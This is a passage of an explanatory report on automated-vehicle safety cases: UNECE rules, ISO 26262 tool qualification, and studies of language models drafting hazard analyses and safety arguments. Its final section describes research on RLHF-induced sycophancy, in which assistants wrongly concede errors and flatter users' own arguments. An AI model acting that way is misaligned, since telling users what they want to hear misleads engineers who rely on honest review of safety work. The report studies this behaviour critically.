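A session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, confirms that the rules rely less on strict tests and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* adds that manufacturers must prove they have covered the operational design domain, and that miles driven do not count as evidence. Foretellix sells software that measures this coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. Under that reading, the taxi's developers would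 have to show that they had tested in rain.

The UN regulation does not appear to require compliance with UL 4600 or the ISO standards. Neither Inside Global Tech's overview, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), nor the summary of the draft in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) names any of them. These are summaries, so the full text could refer to one. A manufacturer can use UL 4600 to prepare its safety case, but an assessor's signature under UL 4600 would not replace the authority's approval.

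The regulation covers systems from level 3 upwards, so it excludes driver assistance such as SMIRK. It will bind manufacturers in places that apply it, such as the European Union and Japan. These places recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer whose safety case satisfies one authority can sell in many markets. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after their adoption, while Foretellix gives January 2027 as the deadline for Regulation No. 185.

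The United States and China have to write their own rules to make the Global Technical Regulation binding. In the US, a bill called the BUILD America 250 Act would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles in interstate commerce, and UL Standards & Engagement is promoting UL 4600 as a way to prepare one. China told the UN working group in January that its national regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

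UN experts are still working out how to test whether a safety case is suitable and how manufacturers should generate the evidence for it. A European Commission paper of 2 October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists both among the items that need further consideration.

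## How does ISO 26262 decide how far to trust a software tool?

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from software that never goes into the car. In the taxi example, a program would probably have compared the network's output with the 3,000 filmed pedestrians and counted the misses. If the program skipped some misses, the claimed miss rate would be wrong, and a reader of the test report could not tell. ISO 26262 addresses this risk in Part 8, Clause 11, "Confidence in the use of software tools". The clause applies to every software tool that engineers use to develop a safety-related system or its parts, including the frameworks that train neural networks.

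### Rating the use of a tool

Engineers start by planning how they will use the tool. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) says they have to record which tool it is, its configuration, the use case, the environment it runs in, the highest ASIL involved and the qualification methods. Roberto Bagnara is a professor at the University of Parma and chief technology officer of a company that makes a code checker.

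Next they rate the tool impact (TI). *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* reduces this to two questions: could a failure of the tool put a safety-related fault into the product, and could it leave such a fault undetected? If the answer to both is no, the rating is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, who wrote the paper, all work at Validas, a Munich firm that sells tool qualification.

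The answers depend on how engineers use the tool. *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022) gives the example of a neural network simulator. If engineers use it only for a quick check and later verify the network fully on the car's hardware, the simulator is TI1. If they do part of the verification only on the simulator, it is TI2, because a simulator error could hide a fault in the product.

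For a TI2 use, engineers rate the tool error detection (TD), their confidence that the process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. High confidence is TD1, medium is TD2, and low or unknown is TD3, so a team that has not checked has to choose TD3.

To rate detection, a team needs a list of what could go wrong. Wildmoser and colleagues recommend general descriptions, such as "file content corrupted", because a list of known bugs would leave out undiscovered ones. In their example, a team packs the product's files into an archive with Zip, unpacks them and compares them with the originals using a second tool, Diff. The comparison would reveal a file that Zip had corrupted.

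The two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL), from a table that LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* reprints from the standard:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TCL1, the team can use the tool without qualifying it. At TCL2 or TCL3, the team needs evidence that the tool is suitable, whatever the ASIL. The team records its reasoning in a report, which a different person must review.

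The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, applies the table to a program that translates a design model into C code. If nobody checks the code systematically, the rating is TD3 and the result is TCL3. If the team verifies all of the code with tests, reviews and static analysis (automated checks that do not run the program), the same generator is rated TD1 and the result is TCL1.

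### Two ways to misread a TCL

Vendors often advertise a TCL as if it were a property of their product. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) repeatedly describes the company's tools as "Qualified TCL 3 up to ASIL D". Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* objects to the similar claim that a tool has "achieved" a TCL, because the level describes what a tool does in a particular project. The Ansys phrase probably means that someone has qualified the tools by methods strict enough for a TCL3 use at ASIL D. A customer still has to check that its own use matches the one in the qualification report.

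Bagnara calls the talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax. LDRA, whose test tools have certificates from two separate organisations, considers an already approved tool the cheapest option in most cases. Both have a commercial interest. The standard allows ratings and qualifications prepared in advance, but Clause 11 has a separate section on their validity, which LDRA describes as a validity check. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) says that the user bears full responsibility and that a qualification holds only for a specific application. A vendor can help by supplying a qualification kit with documentation and tests.

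Bagnara describes the levels as the confidence that a use of a tool requires, which makes TCL1 the lowest. The other misreading is to treat TCL1 as a good mark for the tool. Bagnara's description is safer, because a team can use a code generator full of bugs at TCL1, provided the team reliably catches the errors in the generated code. The wording encourages the misreading, and even Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* calls TCL1 "the highest confidence level".

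In an article on AI toolchains, Validas makes the same point and sums up TCL1 as "don't trust the tool". It adds that TCL1 can cost more than qualifying the tool if people have to check every output by hand. If the team stops reviewing the generated code to save time, the generator may move from TCL1 to TCL3, even if the generator itself hasn't changed.

### Four ways to qualify a tool

Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, explains the four methods that the standard offers for TCL2 and TCL3:

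- **Increased confidence from use:** the team shows that people have already used the tool for the same purpose, in comparable use cases and under similar conditions.
- **Evaluation of the development process:** someone assesses how the supplier developed the tool, measured against a suitable national or international standard.
- **Validation:** the team or the supplier tests the tool to show that the errors in question do not occur or that the process will detect them.
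- **Development to a safety standard:** the supplier developed the tool itself under a standard such as ISO 26262.

The recommendation depends on the TCL and the ASIL. In this table, which combines LDRA's reprint for TCL2 with Bagnara's figures for TCL3, ++ again means highly recommended and + recommended:

| Method | TCL2, ASIL A–C | TCL2, ASIL D | TCL3, ASIL C–D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence from use | ++ | + | + |
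| Evaluation of the development process | ++ | + | + |
| Validation | + | ++ | ++ |
| Development to a safety standard | + | ++ | ++ |

A good track record therefore counts for less as the safety risk rises. Vendors disagree about which methods the standard recommends for TCL2 tools. LDRA writes that validation is the only option for a TCL2 tool at ASIL D, although its own reprint of the standard's table also lists development under a safety standard as highly recommended. Siemens says that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends such development for TCL2, which contradicts the reprint. Siemens validates its own tools and LDRA sells packs for validating its tools, so a buyer would do better to check the table in the standard itself.

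Siemens does have a good argument for validation. Auditing a process does not guarantee that people followed it, and a former quality engineer who co-wrote the article recalls failure to follow the process as the main cause of product defects. Siemens also warns against certificates that claim to cover all future versions of a tool. This matters for AI frameworks because they change quickly, so a good record with last year's release is weaker evidence about this year's.

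The amount of testing needed to validate a tool is a matter of judgement. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes validating a verification tool with a set of tests and considers a subset of all test cases sufficient. Bagnara expects thousands of tests for a program that checks C code against the MISRA rules, and tens of thousands for a compiler.

He also insists on testing the exact configuration the project uses. The 1999 version of the C language leaves 112 behaviours for each compiler to define. Even with only two choices for each, there would be about 5 × 10³³ possible versions of the language. If a team changes a compiler option without updating the code checker's settings to match, the checker may analyse a different program from the one in the car.

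### Adding checks to avoid qualification

Since better detection lowers the TCL, a team can often add a check to its process instead of qualifying a tool. In *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues tried this on a real set of 37 tools for automotive software. They identified 136 use cases and listed the potential errors in each. In the original process, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3. After the team added checks and restrictions, ten dropped to TCL1 and one, at TCL2, still needed qualification.

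The analysis took two days per tool on average. Slotosch and colleagues estimate that this approach takes 60 days for 25 of the tools, including ten days to qualify the one tool that still needed it. With a ready-made classification from the literature, the team would have had to qualify 12 tools, which would take 120 days at the same rate. The ten-day figure assumes that a tool comes with a qualification kit. Without a kit, qualification could take much longer, and the added checks would then save even more time. Most of the authors work at Validas, which developed the software for this kind of analysis.

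Many of the added checks were "quick wins". In one, every call to the compiler was recorded in a log file, which the user inspected for wrong settings. This check justifies TD1 only if the user still reads the log carefully after a hundred entries without a problem. The savings are real, but they depend on assuming that users stay attentive rather than on evidence about the tool.

Standards in other industries give less weight to later checks. Slotosch and colleagues point out that under IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, a team has to qualify a tool in the most critical class even if other steps would catch its errors. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, such checks also don't affect how a tool is classified.

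### A compiler

A compiler produces the machine code that runs in the car, so its errors can end up in the product and it is rated TI2. The main check is to run the compiled program and compare its results with the expected values. Slotosch and colleagues consider it very likely that this comparison will reveal a compiler error in the product's own code. But the same compiler also builds the test program, and an error it introduces there could let a faulty product pass. They suggest repeating the tests with a different compiler at least once before release. Even then, both compilers may contain the same bought-in component and make the same mistake.

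The tests may also cover less of the machine code than they seem to. Bagnara gives the example of a short C function that adds up numbers in a loop. A single test that calls it with the value 1 runs every line of the source code, and also all of the machine code if the compiler doesn't optimise. When the compiler optimises for speed, it adds separate paths that process the numbers in groups, and the test misses some of them. According to Bagnara, tests that fully satisfy the strict MC/DC measure for the source code may reach only 50% to 80% for the machine code.

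A team that ships optimised code and measures coverage only in the source would therefore have trouble defending TD1. It could measure coverage in the machine code, switch off the optimisation, or accept TCL2 and qualify the compiler. Qualification is feasible because C has a written specification, so testers know what the compiler should do with each piece of code.

### A framework that trains the network

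A framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch turns training data into a network's weights. The weights go into the car, so this use is also TI2. Nobody can say in advance what the framework's correct output is, as testers can for the compiler, so the team has to judge the framework by how well the finished network performs.

Guo compares two uses of TensorFlow. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, the tests may not reveal a faulty network, so the rating is TD3, which results in TCL3. Guo considers TD1, and therefore TCL1, reasonable when there are far more images.

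A test with more images is more likely to reveal an error in the framework. Suppose the network has to detect stop signs in 95% of images, but because of such an error it detects only 94%. If the images are independent, the network still has about one chance in five of passing a test with 500 images, but practically no chance with 50,000.

However, a larger test cannot reveal an error that affects training and testing alike. Suppose the framework swaps red and blue whenever it loads an image. The network learns from images with the wrong colours, does well on test images with the same fault, and then receives images with the correct colours in the car. Another tool usually compresses the trained network to fit the car's computer, and a test before this step cannot show the effects of compression. Guo says that verification must eventually take place on the actual hardware. A test on that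 hardware, with images straight from the car's camera, could reveal both errors.

TCL1 is appealing partly for practical reasons. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that developers of automated vehicles rely heavily on open-source tools and libraries not developed to ISO 26262. A carmaker can validate such a tool itself because the source code is public, but Guo warns that this takes a lot of time. Validas also concludes that training tools often belong in TCL1, provided there are robust and independent checks on the result.

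### A script that computes the accuracy

One of those checks is often a short script that scores the network's outputs against the labels and reports whether the network passes. The script is TI2 because it can leave a fault undetected, though a team may be tempted to rate it TI1 since it adds nothing to the car.

Suppose the test set has 10,000 frames with a stop sign. The network detects the sign in 9,000 of them, or 90%, so it should fail the 95% requirement. In 600 of the 1,000 frames it missed, the network found nothing and wrote no output file. The script skips frames without a file, so it divides 9,000 by 9,400 and reports 95.7%. If it had skipped all 1,000 misses, the perfect score might have made somebody suspicious, but 95.7% looks like an ordinary pass.

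Later road tests would probably not reveal the error either, because the car combines many frames of each sign and can often make up for a few extra misses. With no other check on the score, the script is rated TD3, which results in TCL3. The large and complicated framework can be TCL1 while a 50-line script is TCL3. The framework's rating also depends on the script, because the team can claim to catch the framework's errors only if the score is right.

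Validas draws the same conclusion in general terms and recommends TCL3 for tools that verify networks. It earns money from qualifying such tools, but its conclusion follows directly from the standard's table. It also recommends TCL3 for data tools. A labelling program that saves every box slightly too far to the left would put the same error into the training and test data, so the network's test score would stay high.

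To qualify the script, Validas suggests testing it with cases for which the right answer is known. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

TP and TN count the true positives and true negatives, such as signs the network found and empty images in which it detected nothing. FP and FN count the false detections and misses. Testers choose combinations of the four numbers, including edge cases such as a set with no images, and compare the script's result with the correct one.

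If they enter only the four numbers, they will not find the error with the missing files, because it happens before the script applies the formula. They should give the script a complete folder of images, labels and network outputs, including frames for which the network wrote nothing. Alternatively, a second person can write a separate script and compare the scores. ZVEI accepts this kind of redundancy as TD1 for code generators, and for a short script it takes perhaps a day. The second person should work from the written requirement, because a copy of the first script might skip the same files.

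Neither approach shows that accuracy is the right measure. If only 20 of 1,000 test images contain a stop sign, a network that never detects one is 98% accurate. The script would compute this figure correctly, so the mistake is in the acceptance criterion, and qualifying the tool would not reveal it.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

ISO/PAS 8800 covers tools in Clause 15, which is only about four pages long. The main part of the clause has sections on confidence in AI development frameworks, confidence in tools that support the AI safety lifecycle, and principles for training and evaluating models. The material on frameworks adapts ISO/IEC TR 5469, a cross-industry technical report on AI and functional safety. The introduction to ISO's August 2024 draft lists Part 8 of ISO 26262 among the parts that the document tailors or extends. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* says that the principles in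 Clause 11 of Part 8 apply directly to labelling tools, machine-learning frameworks, simulators and verification tools.

Validas also looks for potential tool errors by asking how a tool could damage each dataset property in ISO/PAS 8800. For example, a program that drops images it cannot open harms completeness, and one that overwrites old labels without keeping a record harms traceability. The team can then look for a check against each error, as with any other tool.

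It is less clear how far Clause 15 covers tools that themselves use AI, such as a network that labels images. Ansys says the clause covers both traditional and AI-based tools, and expects a later standard, ISO 22440, to consolidate it. But ISO offers no specific guidelines for AI-based tools. ISO also relates its guidance to three of the usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which cover AI in the product and AI with an indirect effect on safety. It leaves out the two levels for AI that helps engineers develop a product, where Validas places AI agents. Developers who use such a tool, including a language model that drafts safety documents, therefore have to use the general procedure in Clause 11.

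UL 4600 discusses tools in the same chapter as off-the-shelf and legacy components. As elsewhere in the standard, the developer must argue that the risk is acceptable, and an analysis under Clause 11 could be part of the evidence. The safety case makes it easier to see what depends on a tool. In the taxi example, an error in the counting program would be a defeater for the test result and for every claim that relies on that result. A developer could trace those claims upwards from the test report and first check the tools that support the most important ones.

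The draft third edition of Part 8, now out for ballot, still covers tools, and ISO's published scope for it mentions no change to the ratings or methods. The next edition of IEC 61508 may move closer to the automotive approach. According to a comment under Iskande's article, the people revising it want to state more explicitly that a team can check a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool.

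## How well do language models write hazard analyses and safety arguments?

Under the tool rules of ISO 26262, a team that drafts its hazard analysis with a language model must work out which errors to expect and whether anyone would catch them. Researchers have tested models on hazard analyses, safety arguments, defeaters (reasons an argument might fail) and reviews of safety cases. The models usually produce text that resembles an engineer's, but they do much worse at assigning ratings that an expert can mark right or wrong. Few of the studies check whether a generated argument is correct.

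### Rating hazards

The junction example, which a model rated ASIL D and the experts rated ASIL B, comes from the SAFARI benchmark. Wu and colleagues took its 3,000 cases, all of unintended drive force, from HARA workshops in several industrial projects. For each case, the model receives eleven facts, such as the road layout, the weather, the two vehicles' speeds and whether the car has a driver. It describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. It then rates exposure, severity and controllability, gives the resulting ASIL, writes a safety goal and estimates how long the car can tolerate the fault.

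Two functional-safety engineers checked every case and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. They gave the models three solved cases with each new one.

The main score is macro-F1. For a single label, such as ASIL B, F1 combines precision (how many of the model's B ratings are right) and recall (how many of the true B cases it finds):

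F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 70% of the cases were QM and the rest were ASIL A, B or C, a program that always answered QM would be right 70% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.21.

The best macro-F1 for the ASIL was 0.261, out of a possible 1. GPT-5.5 achieved it, with the right ASIL in 41.5% of cases. For comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a few simple rules that use no language model. They ran each of the nine models with two kinds of prompt, which makes 18 set-ups:

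| Rating | Macro-F1 of the rules | Best macro-F1 of a model | Set-ups that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

The rules are crude. For controllability, they give C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is closer than a set safe distance, and C0 otherwise. If 33 m counts as a safe distance, the junction event would be QM under these rules. Even so, most set-ups did worse than the rules on controllability, which depends on what a driver could still do in the time available.

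### When written reasoning makes hazards disappear

In the second kind of prompt, Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. With this prompt, eight of the nine models gave better estimates of how long the car can tolerate the fault. But the share of ASIL A to C cases that the models wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the dataset, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

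Each wrong QM takes an event out of the safety process. Out of 1,000 events that need an ASIL, the models would drop 149 with the ordinary prompt and 410 with written reasoning. Wu and colleagues do not explain the increase, but a likely cause is controllability, on which all nine models scored lower when they wrote out their reasoning. Since a single C0 is enough for QM, a model that overestimates what drivers can do will drop many events. At the junction, the model instead underestimated what the driver could do.

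Accuracy can hide this problem. Qwen3.5-122B gave the right ASIL in 23.7% of cases with the ordinary prompt and in 53.3% with written reasoning, the highest accuracy in the study. Because QM is so common in the dataset, a model can raise its accuracy by answering QM more often, even if it misses more real hazards. Wu and colleagues report the rate of wrong QMs only for all nine models together, so it is unclear whether this happened with Qwen3.5-122B. A team choosing a model should measure that rate separately.

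### How much SAFARI proves

SAFARI covers only one malfunction, so a model might do better or worse on another, such as phantom braking. Some labels are rare, so a few answers can change their scores a lot. No case in the dataset is ASIL D, so any answer of D is wrong. Common scoring software would count D as a fifth label with an F1 of zero, which lowers the average by a fifth. Wu and colleagues do not say whether their software did this. If it did, GPT-5.5's score over the four labels that occur would be about 0.33, which is still low.

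GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's leading model, and none of the nine models came from Anthropic, so the results may understate what the best models can do at the end of 2026. Wu and colleagues did not give engineers the same test. The 90% agreement is between people who checked existing entries, which is easier than rating a case from scratch. A second workshop might disagree with the first on many controllability ratings.

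One of the published error examples raises doubts about the reference texts. In the printed scenario, a car on an urban road at 40 km/h follows another at 20 km/h, with a gap of 33 m. The experts' description places the cars on a downhill road. The model wrote "straight urban road", and Wu and colleagues criticise it for leaving out important details of the surroundings. The model's text did omit the gap and add the unsupported word "straight", but the printed scenario does not mention a slope that the model could have included.

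On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' descriptions of hazardous events scored at most 0.200 for matching the experts' chain of events, while their lists of people at risk scored up to 1.000. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are generally good at describing hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with the low scores for the chain of events. Either the descriptions are poor, or the experts' texts contain facts that the models never received, possibly in more than one case. The ASIL results are more reliable, although a missing detail such as a slope could affect controllability too.

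### A tool that checks its own analysis

A model may do better inside a tool that controls the structure of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tool for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands as well as broken parts. For a command such as "brake", the analyst asks what happens if the controller does not give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too soon or too late. Ordinary code creates an entry for each of these four questions, and the model has to fill it in or explain why the question does not apply. Other code checks for vague requirements and unverified standards. If it finds errors, the tool will not produce a PDF until someone corrects them or an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

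The model also receives 21 written principles, such as not inventing standards and giving every safety constraint a testable condition. A test of these principles used 20 requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as made-up citations or overconfident conclusions, with each response scored from 0 to 2. The mean score was 1.03 without the principles, 1.85 with them, and 1.05 with only general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest.

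The improvement is large, but the requests test much the same behaviour that the principles prescribe. The scoring rules also reflect the researchers' view of what is safe, and Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no practising safety engineer has scored the responses. The test therefore shows that the model follows instructions on how to write an analysis, but not how many hazards it finds.

The number of unsafe commands a model lists does not show how good its analysis is. Under the same instructions, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 per system for three machines, including an emergency brake, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Without an expert's list for comparison, we cannot tell whether GPT-4o missed three quarters of the unsafe commands or Claude Sonnet 4 padded its list. When the tool analysed its own design, the average fell from 143 without any principles to 97 with the full set.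 The researchers suggest that the principles made the analysis more focused, but the tool may also have missed unsafe commands that it had found without them.

### Safety arguments that resemble a reference

In a survey for NASA, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 papers and theses, eight of which tested how well the proposed method worked. In four, researchers tested models on the notation for safety cases, although the answers are in manuals freely available online. In six, they checked whether a model could reproduce something a person had written, such as part of an argument or a list of defeaters. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that the models' abilities extend to full safety arguments in any field.

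They give several reasons for discounting the successful reproductions. The examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model may have repeated text from its training data. They were also small academic examples that left out much of what certifying a real aircraft involves. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the model's argument is good, because the original may be poor.

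In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo templates from earlier safety and security cases, with blanks for the details of a new system. The models produced 320 cases for four systems: an aircraft collision-avoidance system, an underwater robot, an infusion pump and messaging software. The researchers scored how similar these were in meaning to published cases, with 1 for identical texts. The median scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.92, compared with 0.04 to 0.23 when the models received only a one-sentence request.

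Much of the improvement came from facts about the system. For the infusion pump, GPT-4o scored 0.81 with all the supporting information, but only 0.27 with just the template and the rules for reading it. The researchers took those facts, including test results, from the papers that described the systems. The models therefore did well at putting known facts in the right places. They had more trouble when a template left the number of branches open, and sometimes repeated a goal several times. Graydon and Lehman doubt that this kind of help saves much money, because thinking through a safety argument accounts for most of its cost.

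In a later study, *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, the same group (Odu, Belle and Wang) avoided the problem of training data by writing a new safety case. They followed part of the AMLAS method to argue that the component that predicts other road users' movements in Baidu's open-source driving software is safe. They then asked GPT-4o to recreate the case. Its average similarity score was 0.82 when it received the template, an example from another system and material from the researchers' own analysis, and 0.21 when it received a one-sentence request.

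However, the researchers' own case is a doubtful standard. They looked for malfunctions with a single prompt word, "wrongly", so they never considered what happens if the component makes no prediction. They required its predictions to be accurate to 0.001 m on average, although nobody can predict to the millimetre where a pedestrian will be a few seconds later. They also assumed that nobody had observed any erroneous behaviour in operation, and Baidu's engineers have not reviewed the case. If GPT-4o had replaced the one-millimetre requirement with a realistic one, its similarity score would probably have fallen.

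### Finding defeaters

Models may be more useful for finding weaknesses in an argument, called defeaters, because an engineer can discard a bad suggestion. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on individual claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. Human analysts had recorded 123 defeaters for these claims. For each safety case, the model fully matched more than half of the defeaters, partly matched more than a third and missed fewer than 15%, although it received no description of either system. It also found five realistic defeaters for the drone that the analysts had overlooked, including that the drone might have to keep dodging interference such as attacking birds.

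This is a good result for such an old model. Graydon and Lehman criticise a study of the Large Hadron Collider, almost certainly this one, because the model may have seen the example in training. That objection is weaker for the drone safety case, which the researchers had only recently written themselves. But the part they used has only six claims and 20 defeaters.

The model missed 17 defeaters, and Gohar and Lutz found that it had trouble with those that challenge an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider relies on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The analysts questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model's output did not raise this issue. The missing umbrellas in the taxi example are the same kind of defeater.

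The study also does not report how many useless suggestions an engineer would have to read, though some were repetitive or far-fetched, such as budget constraints. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing models with a cheaper alternative, a checklist of common defeaters. UL 4600's prompts already serve much the same purpose, so a fair test would count the defeaters a model finds after engineers have worked through those prompts.

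Somebody also has to judge which suggestions are good, and experts often disagree about that. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for the collider and for an adaptive cruise control. In an earlier study, two reviewers had rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why, on a scale from 0 to 2. For the cruise control, they gave the same rating for "why" in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. By chance alone, they would have agreed in about 57%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is therefore slightly negative:

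κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the highest of the six values in the study was 0.44. Both reviewers still gave most of the 75 defeaters the top rating for "why", one to 55 and the other to 50, but they disagreed about which explanations were weak.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner trained small programs to rate defeaters, mainly using those to which both reviewers had given the same ratings, and tested the programs on the rest. They report an average F1 of 0.84, which appears to count a rating as correct if it matches either reviewer. If so, a program that always answered 2 would be marked correct whenever one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2. Measured against one reviewer at a time, the programs had F1 scores from 0.32 to 0.76. The version the researchers considered best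 overall gave a 2 in 169 of 184 ratings, and a program that approves nearly everything would be little help to an engineer sorting through the suggestions.

### Models as reviewers

Language models can also review a complete safety case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published cases against four criteria, from correct notation to the strength of the argument. Three kinds of prompt, each repeated five times, gave 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated them all, from 1 (best) to 5, for how informative, coherent and useful they were. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average of 1.95 when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and a sample review. The reviews generally scored worst on usefulness. Even with that prompt, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 3 for usefulness when it criticised the strength of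 the argument.

The models' reviews were uneven. For example, the infusion pump's safety case claims that the pump guards against overdose but offers no evidence. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the gap and suggested adding test results. Gemini noticed it too, but also wrongly reported that the underdose claim lacked evidence, probably because the two claims have the same label. All four models overlooked some unsupported claims, even though a missing branch in the argument is much easier to see than a wrong assumption.

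The models also agreed with one another only about as much as chance would produce. When they rated the cases on a five-point scale, multi-rater kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Asking a second model to confirm a review would therefore have added little assurance. These figures are rough because they come from only four cases, and all four models are now old.

The safety cases that Yu and colleagues used, including the one for the sample review, were also small, with between 24 and 76 elements. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The favourable results also rest on fewer systems than one would expect from the number of papers, because the studies reuse some of them. The pump and the messaging software also appear in the 2024 study of templates, the Baidu case appears in this one too, and both studies of defeaters use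 the collider.

A test on AI safety research gives some indication of how well newer models judge safety work. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between two research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Random guessing would reach 60% on 92 pairs about once in 25 attempts, so the differences between models may be partly luck. Research proposals differ from safety cases, which have a fixed structure and evidence to check. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a newer model will be a better judge.

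For now, engineers have to check what the models write. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and that nobody knows how well people do it. At SAFARI's rate for the ordinary prompt, a model would drop 149 of 1,000 events that need an ASIL. An engineer who caught nine in ten of these errors would leave about 15 events without a safety goal. Engineers working alone also overlook hazards, and they might do worse. To find out, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same vehicle, give only one group a model's draft, and count the hazards each group misses.

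## What does training on human approval do to safety documents?

How a language model's text reads affects whether engineers catch its mistakes. Most chatbots get some of their style from preference tuning, which trains a model to give answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. But raters can only reward what looks right to them in the time they have, so a model trained this way might write hazard analyses that are easier to approve but no more correct. It might also be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

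### How votes become a reward

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and then to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference tuning usually follows. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a reward model, a separate program that gives each answer a score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual formula turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into the probability that a rater picks A:

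P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance. The developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. They then train the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this changes the probability of each answer as follows:

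new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

The number β sets how hard the training pushes towards reward.

Suppose a model is asked to list the hazards of an automatic brake. One answer reads smoothly but leaves out phantom braking, and the other is complete but clumsy. One rater in five notices the omission and picks the complete answer. The other raters pick the incomplete answer 70% of the time, so it wins 56% of the comparisons and gets a score 0.24 higher. If the model gave the incomplete answer 30% of the time before training, then with β = 5 it will give it 59% of the time afterward, although no rater wanted a hazard left out. If half the raters had noticed the omission, the incomplete answer would have won only 35% of the comparisons, and the same training would have reduced its frequency to about 2%.

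Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on questions in which the user states a wrong belief. They scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

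### The early evidence

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also judged an argument more favourably when the user claimed to have written it, which is a problem for an engineer who wants a model's opinion of their own safety case.

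The researchers also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, but no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6%. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

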